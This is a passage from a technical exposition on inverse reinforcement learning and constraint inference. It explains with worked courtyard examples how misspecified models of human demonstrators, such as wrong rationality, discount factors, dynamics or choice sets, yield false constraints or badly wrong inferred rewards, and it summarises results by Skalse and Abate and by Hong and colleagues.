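The recordings fit two explanations almost equally well. If nothing is forbidden and β is 5, the chance that all ten walkers take the best route is 93%. If the other two routes are forbidden, the chance is 100% whatever β is. A learner that estimated β and the constraints together would need some other basis for choosing between the two explanations.

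The false bans in this example do not affect the robot while the best route is open. If building work closes that route, they will leave the robot with no route it treats as permitted. Common tests would not reveal the problem in advance. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) scores methods by how often the robot breaks the true constraint and how much reward it earns before doing so. A robot that wrongly bans two routes it doesn't need would score perfectly. The paper also reports that moderate random disturbances to the robots' movements led two methods to learn stricter constraints, and it describes this as a benefit because violations became rarer. The stricter constraints may well have included false ones, which a violation rate would not show.

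A single β can also be right for some features of a choice and wrong for others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a paper on inferring rewards, points out that the usual model assumes demonstrators are equally rational about every feature. That assumption may fail if demonstrators have limited attention or if the training situations don't exercise some features enough. For example, a walker may be careful about time but rarely notice which paths are shaded. If the nominal reward gives shade its full value, the learner will expect the walker to take the shaded path and may infer that the path is closed when the walker doesn't.

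Too low a β can also hide real constraints. Suppose one forbidden route is worth 2 more than each of 99 permitted routes. The share of walkers expected on it is

p = e^(2β) / (e^(2β) + 99).

At β = 3 this is 80%, and a ban reduces the KL divergence by 1.62. At β = 0.05 it is 1.1%, the reduction is only 0.011, and the algorithm misses the constraint. A much smaller error has the same result, because the reduction is below the threshold of 0.1 for any assumed β under about 1.17. The recordings again don't reveal the error, because walkers who respect the ban spread evenly over the 99 equally good permitted routes whatever their β.

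If the best route is permitted, setting β too high can lead the learner to ban it. Suppose the walkers' true β is 0.05 and the learner assumes 3. The learner expects 80% of them to take the best route, but only 1.1% do. Ten recordings will omit that route 89% of the time, and the learner will then ban it. No setting of β is cautious in every respect, because overestimating it creates false constraints on attractive options, while underestimating it creates false constraints on unattractive options and misses real bans on attractive ones.

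### Slips

A hard constraint should have q = 0, but people make mistakes. If demonstrators break a real rule on 1% of trips, the chance that the recordings contain at least one violation is 18% with twenty demonstrations and 63% with a hundred. One violation is enough to make the learner reject the rule, so more data makes this error more likely. Scobee and Sastry note that the learner may then adopt a less restrictive set of constraints. How much of the rule it misses depends on which candidate constraints it considers. If someone steps on a corner of a forbidden courtyard, a learner with a separate candidate for each square misses only that corner, while a learner whose only candidate is the whole courtyard misses the entire rule.

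Neural-network methods such as Anwar and colleagues' are more forgiving, because the network's output for a forbidden action can be very small without being zero. To see the effect, let the output for one route be z and leave the outputs for all the others at 1. The likelihood is highest when the share of walkers that the model expects on the route equals the share observed there:

pz / (pz + 1 − p) = q, which gives z = [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)].

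Frequencies do matter in this kind of method. In the first courtyard example, where crossing takes 40 seconds and going around takes 60, p/(1 − p) is e², or about 7.4. If 1% of walkers cross despite a ban, the output z is 0.001, and the network still classifies crossing as forbidden. If 20% cross, z is 0.03, and if half do, it is 0.14. The output rises above one half, to 0.54, only when 80% of walkers cross.

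*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar pattern in experiments where simulated experts took random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of their trajectories broke the rule. The maximum-entropy method, a version of Anwar and colleagues' approach, was the most robust of the four methods tested, although its performance dropped sharply at 80%. Two methods that learn to tell expert behavior from other behavior, without a maximum-entropy model, were especially vulnerable. However, even with clean demonstrations, the maximum-entropy method's policies broke the rule in 40% of runs with HalfCheetah, the robot in the benchmark's main example of this test.

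### Who gets recorded

The learner can be wrong about q even if its model of how people choose is perfect. Suppose the learner knows that half of all walkers enter by the north door and half by the east door, but the only camera is at the east door. Only walkers who enter from the north step on the square just inside the north door, and all of them do. The learner therefore expects half of the recorded walkers to step on that square, but none do. Adding a ban on the square reduces the KL divergence by ln 2, or 0.69, and after twenty recordings it makes the data about a million times as probable, so the robot concludes that it may not use the north door.

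Additional recordings from the same camera make this worse, since each one doubles the apparent evidence. The inference depends on the share of *recorded* trajectories that touch the candidate, which is zero here, although half of all walkers touch it.

The learner can easily fix this by making a separate prediction for each recording, starting from the door where that recording begins. It will then no longer predict that anyone from the east door will appear at the north one. But this works only for differences that the recordings reveal. If people cross the courtyard on dry afternoons and the camera runs on wet mornings, the learner needs both the time of each recording and information about how the weather changes people's choices.

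When the rule for selecting recordings is known, the learner can allow for it. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry consider environments with chance events, where someone can violate a constraint by accident. They assume that whoever supplied the demonstrations left out all such failures. The frequency of an action that fails with probability f is therefore multiplied by 1 − f, and the resulting frequencies are scaled up to sum to 1. Suppose an icy path and a dry path are equally popular, and half of the icy walks end in a pond and are left out. One third of the recorded walks will then be on the icy path, as their formula predicts. They describe the result as the demonstrators' apparent behavior, not their actual behavior.

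### Options the demonstrator never had

People may also avoid a route because they don't know it exists or can't use it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study robots that are wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

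A constraint learner would make a different mistake, because it treats the shopper's tastes as known. If the cheap pack is worth 1 more and β = 3, the learner predicts that 95% of purchases will be the cheap pack. Five purchases of the expensive pack are then about four million times as probable with a ban on the cheap pack as without one. The learner would correctly infer that the shopper was not choosing between two packs. But mathematically, a hard constraint is just a set of missing options, so the data can't show whether an option was forbidden, impossible or unnoticed.

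Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the options the robot assumes relate to the person's actual options, and by whether the best option was available to the person. They exclude cases where the person chooses something the robot thought impossible, because the robot could detect the error immediately and fall back on a safe policy.

| Class | The robot's assumed options | Was the best option available to the person? | Usual effect on the robot's confidence | Mean regret |
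|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the person's and others | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly different from the person's | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the person's and others | No | Too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly different from the person's | No | Varied | 2.059 |

These results come from four 20-by-20 grids containing patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from a randomly chosen set. The robot assumed the person had chosen from a different set, and inferred the rewards for lava and for passing time. There were 24 trials for each class. *Regret* is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true set, so a negative figure means the error helped.

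The median regret was zero in every class, so the errors often didn't change what the robot did. The average for B3 is high because of a few cases with very high regret. Its worst case had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for B2 and 1.2 for A3. In B3, the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot considers. In one example, the demonstrated path was longer and crossed more lava than any path the robot thought possible, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long paths and lava.

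Freedman and colleagues also prove that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the robot's and person's sets swapped. Swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain, so the two cancel. Real errors are probably less symmetrical, since a robot can consider every path on a map and a person usually can't.

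Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that their random sets are unrealistic, but also tested one plausible human bias. A person asked to show a path to a goal may consider only paths that end there. The robot treated the goal as one source of reward among others and assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This small error produced a regret of 0.67.

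They suggest erring toward assuming a large set of options, which makes the harmless A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This advice looks risky for constraint inference. Any option that the robot lists but the demonstrator never considered has q = 0. If that option is better than the demonstrator's choice, as the cheap peanuts are, the robot will readily ban it. Worse options can also lead to a ban if many of them share a feature. Suppose a walker always takes the only route he knows, and the robot lists ten others, each worth 1 less. At β = 3, the robot expects only 3.3% of walks to follow each of the ten, which is too few for it to ban any single route. But if all ten cross the grass, it expects 33% of walks to do so, and it will forbid walking on grass.

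Remote-controlled robots are a common example of this problem. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes people who control a robotic arm with a joystick that moves it along only some axes at a time. They have to switch modes to change direction, so even skilled operators produce slow, segmented movements. If a constraint learner was built on the assumption that these operators could move the arm along several axes at once, it would infer that smooth diagonal movement is forbidden. This is a false constraint for a robot that controls its own motors, because the limit comes from the joystick.

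Li and colleagues avoid the problem by learning only how close each state is to the goal and letting the robot find its own way there. On a real arm, their method completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 for direct imitation. However, they mention that operators' movements are also limited for hardware safety. A robot that treats every gap in the demonstrations as a limit of the interface could therefore miss a constraint meant to protect it.

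### When more data helps

More demonstrations remove a false constraint if at least one of them takes the permitted route. In the gate example, where a share q = 2.2% of demonstrations use the gate, it takes 136 demonstrations for a 95% chance that at least one does. If there are m permitted candidates and at least a share q of demonstrations touches each one, then N = ln(m/δ)/q demonstrations are enough to touch them all with probability at least 1 − δ. With thirty candidates and δ = 5%, that is about 290 demonstrations for q = 2.2% and about 11,600 for the more careful demonstrator with β = 6.

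As with "he am", the inference needs a lower bound on how often something would appear if it were permitted. The learner gets this bound from its model of the demonstrator, but the number of demonstrations needed depends on how the demonstrator actually behaves. In the gate example, the model implies that one or two trips should be enough.

Some randomness in the demonstrations is useful. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) found that a little noise from slippery ground improved the constraints its method recovered, possibly because accidental detours reveal more of the permitted area. Too much noise made the recovered constraints worse.

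If a bias is deterministic, no amount of data will help. A perfect optimizer who halves the value of delayed rewards will always take the colonnade, so q is zero for the gate. The same is true of the unnoticed peanuts, the joystick and the north door. In the gate example, if the learner still assumes β = 3, each additional demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the false ban by about 20.

More data can also make a learner worse at inferring rewards. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports a test with simulated people and a robot arm in which the learner's model included only two of the three features that mattered. The learner's performance declined as the people stated more preferences, because it interpreted their answers as information about those two features. The error was in the features, not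 the noise model, but the mechanism is similar because the learner could not represent the true explanation for the answers.

Whether more data reveals a missed constraint depends on the stopping rule. In the example with 99 permitted routes and β = 0.05, a ban on the forbidden route always reduces the KL divergence by 0.011, so the algorithm will miss it however many people avoid that route. A rule based on the likelihood of the whole data set would eventually detect it. The data would be 20 times as probable with the ban as without it after 270 demonstrations, compared with two if the learner assumed β = 3. However, under such a rule, a weakly supported false constraint would also gain apparent evidence until somebody broke it.

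Methods that fit frequencies can remain wrong even when every permitted route appears in the data. With unlimited recordings of the myopic demonstrator, the formula for z implies that Anwar and colleagues' network outputs e^(−6.75), or about 0.0012, for the gate, leaving aside the extra term that pushes outputs toward 1. The exponent is −3 × 2.25, where 3 is β and 2.25 is the difference between the gate's value to the learner and its value to the demonstrator. The demonstrator's impatience thus leads the network to classify the gate as almost completely prohibited. A single trip through the gate would have ruled out the ban in Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, but here it only makes the network's estimate of a small number more precise.

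Gaurav and colleagues' method learns soft constraints, such as a limit on average energy use per trip. It alternates between finding the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint so that the policies found so far exceed the limit while the expert, on average, stays within it. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealized version ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the expert's, provided that only one policy earns the expert's reward. Their practical version simplifies how the constraint is adjusted and loses this guarantee, though it still converged in their experiments.

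They conjecture that if the demonstrations are suboptimal, the method will learn alternative constraints that make those demonstrations optimal. This is plausible because the procedure can't settle on the expert's policy while a policy that earns more reward remains feasible. Applied to the myopic demonstrator, it could learn a rule that walkers may use the gate on no more than 2.2% of trips. The best policy under that rule would use the gate on 2.2% of trips and the colonnade on the rest, almost exactly as the demonstrator does. Further recordings would only make the 2.2% estimate more precise.

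## The view that small modeling errors can ruin the inference

Many of the mistakes in the previous section were large, such as halving the value of delayed rewards. Skalse and Abate have tried to determine exactly which mistakes a learner can make about its demonstrator and still get a good answer. They study inverse reinforcement learning without constraints and conclude that a tiny error in the behavioral model can make the inferred reward badly wrong, even with unlimited data.

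In their setup, a demonstrator with the true reward R\* follows the policy g(R\*). The learner receives this exact policy, as if it had infinitely many recordings. It then picks a reward R_H that would produce the same policy under its own model, so that f(R_H) = g(R\*). They ask how different R_H can be from R\*.

### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022) use two standards to judge an inferred reward. The weaker standard requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, which matters if a robot can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

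A learner that assumes perfect optimization tolerates no mistakes under either standard. A perfect optimizer's behavior shows only which actions are best, so if the demonstrator departs from perfect optimization at all, the learner either finds no reward that fits or infers one with different best actions.

Inference is less sensitive to modeling errors when it assumes Boltzmann rationality with noise on single actions. The learner recovers the optimal policies whenever the demonstrator gives every action a nonzero probability and the best actions the highest. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a walker takes the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 will identify the best route but conclude that the other two are equally good.

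To recover the whole ranking, the learner can be wrong only about β. Any error in β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. If the walkers have β = 3 and the learner assumes β = 6, it will infer values of 1, 0.5 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, and these rank every policy the same way. A constraint learner with a fixed nominal reward can't compensate for the error by rescaling that reward.

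Maximum causal entropy likewise recovers the ranking only if the error is in its own noise setting. Confusing it with Boltzmann rationality can reverse a preference. Suppose there are two ways across the courtyard and one way around, as in the fountain example, and the way around is worth 0.1 more than either way across. With β = 1, a maximum causal entropy walker crosses 64% of the time, because crossing keeps two options open. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that crossing is worth 0.59 more than going around.

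The 2022 paper also proves that none of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner has the wrong discount factor γ or the wrong dynamics (the probabilities of each next state). This result concerns exact recovery. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would still give a nearly correct reward and left the question for later work, but their next paper proved that it does not always do so.

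### Rewards that behavior cannot tell apart

The proofs depend on two ways to change a reward without changing how it ranks policies. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. A refundable deposit works this way. Suppose walkers pay 180 to enter the courtyard and get 200 back when they leave, one step later. If γ = 0.9, the refund is worth 0.9 × 200 = 180 at the moment of entry, so the deposit makes no difference to anyone's choice.

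*S′-redistribution* moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. If a step on an icy path leads to a slip half the time, a reward of 0 for either outcome gives the same expected reward as −10 for a slip and +10 for staying upright.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if these two changes and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other.

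### Measuring the error in a reward

In their 2024 conference paper, Skalse and Abate needed a way to measure how wrong an inferred reward is. The ordinary distance between reward values, which Joey Hong and colleagues had used in an earlier analysis, doesn't work well. Multiplying a reward by a thousand puts it far from the original without changing any choice, and two rewards with tiny values can be almost identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

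They use a distance called STARC instead, which Skalse and other co-authors introduced in 2023. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. Use potential shaping and S′-redistribution to make each reward as small as possible, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Call the result c(R).
2. Divide c(R) by its own size, so that only its direction remains.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

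As a formula,

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖.

If a reward gives all policies the same value, c(R) is zero and the formula uses zero in place of the fraction. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that gives all policies the same value is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't.

In the gate example from the previous section, the three routes were worth 2, 1 and 0 without discounting, but −0.25, 1 and 0 to the impatient demonstrator. A learner that inferred the values without allowing for impatience would arrive at the second set. For a single choice like this, the first step subtracts the average. After the second step, the two sets are (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (−0.53, 0.80, −0.27), and the distance between them is 0.77. The inferred reward is therefore a worse estimate of the undiscounted values than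 the assumption that the demonstrator didn't care which route to take.

The STARC distance also bounds the harm the error can do. Suppose a robot switches to a policy that scores at least as high as its old one under the inferred reward. Its loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. Some such switch always causes a loss of at least a smaller constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC, a more widely used measure, lacks them. It can assign a distance close to 1 to rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution, so every standard model would appear to fail even when it was correct.

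### The definition and the errors that pass

Skalse and Abate define a model f as *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can also produce.
4. The two models are not the same.

The important condition is the first, which requires every reward the learner might infer to lie within ε of the truth. The second requires the model to work when it is correct, and the third ensures that the learner never encounters behavior that is impossible under its model.

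Theorem 1 describes every error that meets this definition, for any model that when correct recovers the exact ranking, as Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy do. Such a model f is ε-robust to g if and only if g(R) = f(t(R)), where t moves every reward by a distance of at most ε. The demonstrator must behave exactly as the learner assumes, but as though pursuing a slightly different reward. For example, a Boltzmann-rational walker who values the best of the three routes at 1.9 instead of 2 causes an error of only 0.015.

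Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a much longer treatment of the subject, calculate how large a change is allowed. Apart from changes that preserve the ranking, t can alter a reward by at most sin(2 arcsin ε) times the size of c(R), which is about 20% of that size for ε = 0.1. (The conference paper's limit is about half as large because its proof leaves out the ½ in the distance.)

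Keeping t within the limit for every reward is demanding. Treating an impatient person as patient might cause no error when every route gives its reward immediately, but the same mistake moves the reward by 0.77 in the gate example.

### Almost the right behavior

Skalse and Abate call a model g a *δ-perturbation* of f if the policies that the two models produce differ by at most δ for every reward. If f is correct and δ is small, g always predicts almost the right behavior. Even a learner with the right model faces errors of this kind, because it must estimate the demonstrator's policy from a finite number of recordings.

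According to Theorem 2, a model is ε-robust to all such perturbations if and only if rewards more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. By Theorem 3, no continuous model has this property for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy.

Suppose route A is worth 0.01 more than route B. With β = 1, 50.25% of walkers take A. If B were worth 0.01 more instead, 49.75% would take A. The two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, so their distance is 1, but a learner would need around 160,000 recordings to tell them apart reliably. Making the difference in value smaller brings the policies arbitrarily close together.

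Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this isn't very worrying by itself, because it involves rewards close to zero. A walker who takes the wrong route here loses only 0.01. The error is total under STARC because STARC measures losses relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is also 0.01.

The theorem still applies if every reward must have a certain size. Two routes worth 100.01 and 100 make up a large reward, but the preference between them is just as hard to infer from behavior. The theorem doesn't apply if the size of c(R), the part of the reward that affects the ranking, must stay between a lower and an upper limit. Boltzmann rationality would then be robust to sufficiently small perturbations for any chosen ε, although they might have to be very small. The upper limit is necessary because people with very strong preferences almost always take the best route, so their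 behavior reveals little about how they rank the others. With these limits, the learner must know roughly how much is at stake for the demonstrator, and errors in β are harmless only while the rescaled reward stays within the limits.

Continuity also helps explain why tolerance for a wrong β is not limited to the standard models. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate consider a continuous model in which multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the policy. Shrinking any reward toward zero would then leave its policy unchanged, so by continuity every reward would have to produce the same policy as a reward of zero. Any useful continuous model must therefore respond to the size of the reward. They infer that many other models should also tolerate an error in how strongly demonstrators respond to that size.

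### A slightly wrong discount factor

Theorem 4 applies to every model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, including all three standard models. If the learner's γ differs at all from the demonstrator's, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds in any environment where actions sometimes affect what happens next.

Skalse and Abate explain the theorem with three states, where an agent can go from the first to the last either directly or through the middle one. The courtyard can be the middle state. Suppose crossing is worth 2, received on entry, and going around is worth 1. The walkers have γ = 0.9 and β = 1, so 73% of them cross. Adding the deposit of 180, refunded as 200, changes nothing for them, because the refund is worth 180 on entry. For someone with γ = 0.89, the refund is worth only 178 on entry, so the deposit is a loss of 2 and going around becomes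 the better choice.

| True reward | Advantage of crossing at γ = 0.9 | Share of walkers who cross | Advantage of crossing at γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deposit | +1 | 73% | +1 |
| Deposit | +1 | 73% | −1 |

A learner that assumes γ = 0.89 observes the same behavior in both cases and infers that crossing has an advantage of 1. If there is a deposit, the correct advantage at γ = 0.89 is −1. The walkers make only one choice, so this sign error reverses the whole ranking, and the STARC distance is 1.

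The threshold of 0.5 in the theorem comes from the same kind of pair. If two possible true rewards produce identical behavior but are a distance of 1 apart, any inferred reward must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly perpendicular. By their formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart. An error of 0.5 is still large, since it is as far from the truth as complete indifference.

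In this example, the refund must exceed 100 to reverse an advantage of 1 when γ is off by 0.01, and 1,000 when γ is off by 0.001. The theorem relies on allowing rewards of any size, so no error in γ is small enough to be safe. If the designers know that nothing in the courtyard is worth anywhere near 100, a small error in γ can shift the comparison only slightly. But ordinary decisions such as studying for a degree can involve large sacrifices followed by larger benefits, and a modest error about a student's patience could change whether the degree looks worthwhile.

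The discount factor γ is also hard to get right. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, and that reinforcement learning researchers typically choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

The theorem compares the true and inferred rewards at the same discount factor, but a robot could keep using the γ with which it inferred the reward. In the example, a robot that plans with γ = 0.89 and its inferred reward will cross the courtyard, as walkers with γ = 0.9 prefer to. This works in general under Boltzmann rationality, as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned. The learner takes the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state to be the best one, and for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator it is. The error matters when the robot uses the reward in a different environment, or when someone treats it as a description of what people want.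 Skalse and Abate write that they are mainly interested in learning what people want, and that imitation doesn't require the inferred reward to be the true one.

### Slightly wrong dynamics

Theorem 5 gives the same result for errors about the dynamics. If a model's predictions don't change under S′-redistribution, and the learner has the wrong next-state probabilities for even one action in one state, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

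Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid on which the demonstrator may slip. On slippery ground, a demonstrator who tries to step right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. On dry ground, every step goes where intended. Suppose one reward gives +1 for any movement to the right, including diagonals, and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and +2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for movements to the left. On slippery ground, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Trying to go left earns an average of −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so no amount of behavior on slippery ground can distinguish the two rewards. On dry ground, the first reward favors going right and the second favors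 going left.

People on the slippery grid mostly try to go right. A learner that assumes the ground is dry will infer from their behavior that moving straight right is good, but under the second reward it is bad.

In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate prove that the same ambiguity causes trouble even if the learner's model is perfect. If a robot learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another with different dynamics or a different γ, every group of rewards that the demonstrations can't distinguish contains pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. For example, even with a correct model of the slippery grid, a learner couldn't work out from the demonstrations which way to go once the ground dried.

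### Ruling out the worst cases

These theorems show that a learner with a slightly wrong model isn't guaranteed to give a good answer, but they don't show how often it will give a bad one. A model fails the definition if there is even one bad pair of rewards. The conference paper therefore suggests restricting the set of rewards so that no bad pairs remain, and the longer paper examines how much this could help.

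Skalse and Abate argue that it does little good to restrict only which rewards the learner prefers or only what the true reward could be. They show that the learner's preference for some rewards over others barely affects the results if the true reward could be anything. In the courtyard, a learner that favors simple explanations will still be wrong if there really is a deposit. Assumptions about the true reward are not enough either, because for every true reward the learner could infer a very different one that fits the behavior equally well. Knowing that there is no deposit doesn't help if the learner can still infer one.

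Restricting both the true reward and the rewards the learner considers can remove some of the failures. Suppose the learner knows that only one transition in the environment carries any reward, and considers only rewards of that kind. No two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, so the proof of Theorem 4 no longer works. The 2022 paper attributes this to γ having no effect on which policies are optimal in this case. That is true in deterministic environments but not in stochastic ones. Someone choosing between a 50% chance of reaching the reward now and a certainty of reaching it two steps later should wait if γ = 0.8, since 0.8² = 0.64 is more than 0.5, and should gamble if γ = 0.6, since 0.6² = 0.36 is less.

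A more natural restriction is to let the reward depend on the state and action but not on the next state. No two such rewards differ by S′-redistribution alone, so Theorem 5 no longer applies directly. But Skalse and Abate point out that combining redistribution with shaping can still turn one of these rewards into another, by adding the expected value of γΦ(s′) and subtracting Φ(s). That expected value depends on the dynamics, so a learner with the wrong dynamics can still confuse rewards that rank policies differently. They also show that, on any restricted set, Boltzmann rationality recovers the full ranking despite wrong dynamics only if the mistake has the same effect on behavior as a change in β, which few mistakes about ice are likely to have.

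A restriction is useful only if the true reward satisfies it, but this doesn't have to be certain. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the true reward belongs to some set of simple rewards. If the learner chooses from that set whenever it can, and the model is ε-robust on the set, then the inferred reward will be within ε of the truth with at least 95% probability. This seems the most promising way to get a useful guarantee, but someone has to find a set that is realistic and free of bad pairs, and the longer paper offers only preliminary results. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and developing algorithms that tolerate errors in the model.

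### People who do not discount exponentially

All three standard models use a constant discount factor, γ. Research suggests that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. For example, a person might divide a reward's value by 1 + t if it is t days away. They would prefer 10 today to 15 tomorrow, which is worth only 7.5 to them. But they would also prefer 15 in eleven days (worth 1.25) to 10 in ten days (worth 0.91), and no single γ can account for both choices.

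The conference paper left open whether a version of Theorem 4 holds for such people. In related work, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't infer enough about the reward from their behavior to identify the correct optimal policy. This problem comes from ambiguity, not misspecification, so an accurate model of how people discount would not be enough to solve it.

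## The view that better demonstrator models give proportionately better inferences

Skalse and Abate require a model to work for every possible reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask the more practical question of whether inferred rewards improve as researchers improve their models of human behavior. No model of people will ever be perfect, so if tiny errors always ruined the inference, there would be little point in inferring rewards from behavior. They find that tiny errors can ruin it, but under certain assumptions the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in the model.

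The setting is inverse reinforcement learning without constraints, so the learner infers only a reward. The reward depends on a list of numbers θ, such as the value of saving a minute and the value of walking in the shade. The demonstrator's true numbers are θ\*. For each possible θ, the learner's model gives every action *a* in every state *s* a probability π_θ(a | s). The learner's estimate, θ̂, is the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. The error in the reward is the ordinary distance between θ̂ and θ\*. The error in the model is the KL divergence between what the demonstrator does and what the model predicts for θ\*.

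### A small bias that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues' first result counts against the optimistic view. They prove that a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the learner's model, whatever the true reward, and still lead the learner to infer a reward far from the true one. They illustrate this with a bandit, a decision problem in which a choice has no later consequences.

A choice between two routes shows how a small error in the demonstrator model can produce a large error in the inference. Suppose crossing the courtyard is worth θ, going around is worth 0, and the learner assumes β = 1. If θ is 10, the learner expects all but one in 22,000 walkers to cross. Suppose also that the walkers follow the model exactly when θ is below 10, but act as though crossing were worth θ + 990 when θ is 10 or more. At any θ, the share who cross is then within 0.005 percentage points of the learner's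 prediction. But when the true value is 10, a learner with unlimited recordings will infer 1,000. Replacing 990 with a larger number can make the error arbitrarily large, and starting the bias at 20 instead of 10 makes the difference in behavior far smaller.

An error like this is possible only if the learner's model predicts almost the same behavior for two very different rewards. The learner chose θ̂ because it fits the recordings at least as well as θ\* does. If θ\* fits almost perfectly, both predictions must be close to the recorded behavior and therefore to each other. A bias that pushes behavior slightly in the wrong direction is then enough to cause the error. Hong and colleagues call such biases adversarial and consider their positive result, which assumes there are no such biases, more important.

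The size of this error depends partly on how Hong and colleagues measure it, as Skalse and Abate objected. A robot that values crossing at 1,000 takes the same route as one that values it at 10. The error would matter only if the robot had to weigh crossing against something new, such as a toll of 500.

### Strong log-concavity

The positive result requires the learner's model to be *strongly log-concave*. This means that there is a number c > 0 such that, for every state, every action and any two sets of parameters θ and θ′,

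log π_θ′(a | s) ≤ log π_θ(a | s) + g · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²,

where g is the gradient of log π_θ(a | s) with respect to θ. On a graph of an action's log-probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downward everywhere, at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)x². The average log-probability of the recorded actions then has a single peak, and it falls away from that peak at a guaranteed rate.

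In the two-route example with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted share of walkers who cross. If the designers know that θ lies between −2 and 2, c is 0.105, but it falls to 0.000045 if they know only that θ lies between −10 and 10, because the curve is almost flat when nearly everyone makes the same choice. With no limit on θ, no positive c exists. The assumption needs an upper limit on rewards, as Skalse and Abate's own positive result does.

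With unlimited data, Hong and colleagues' bound is

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between the demonstrator's choices and the model's predictions for θ\*).

The average is over the states that the demonstrator visits. The proof is short:

1. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions under π_θ. Since θ̂ is at the peak, strong log-concavity implies that L(θ\*) is lower than L(θ̂) by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ\*‖².
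2. No prediction can have a higher average log-probability than the demonstrator's own policy, and that policy beats the prediction for θ\* by exactly the KL divergence.
3. L(θ̂) therefore exceeds L(θ\*) by at most the KL divergence, and combining this with the first step gives the bound.

Suppose the true value of crossing, θ, is 1. The model then predicts that 73.1% of walkers will cross, but 75% do, which gives a KL divergence of 0.00093. If θ is restricted to between −2 and 2, the bound limits the error in θ to 0.13. The learner infers 1.10, an error of 0.10. If θ could be anywhere between −10 and 10, the bound would be 6.4, which is too loose to be useful, even though the actual error would still be 0.10.

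The bound is linear in the KL divergence, but it limits the *square* of the distance. A small KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in choice probabilities, so the limit on the distance is roughly proportional to the difference itself. In this sense, a better model gives a proportionately better reward. If 73.3% of walkers crossed instead of 75%, the difference would be about a tenth as large, and so would the limit on the error in θ.

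Strong log-concavity also implies that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. In the refundable deposit example, walkers behave identically with and without the deposit, so the likelihood has a flat ridge instead of a peak, and c is zero. Designers can avoid the problem by describing the reward with a few features that can't represent anything like a deposit, provided the true reward fits this description.

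### Wrong beliefs and short-sightedness

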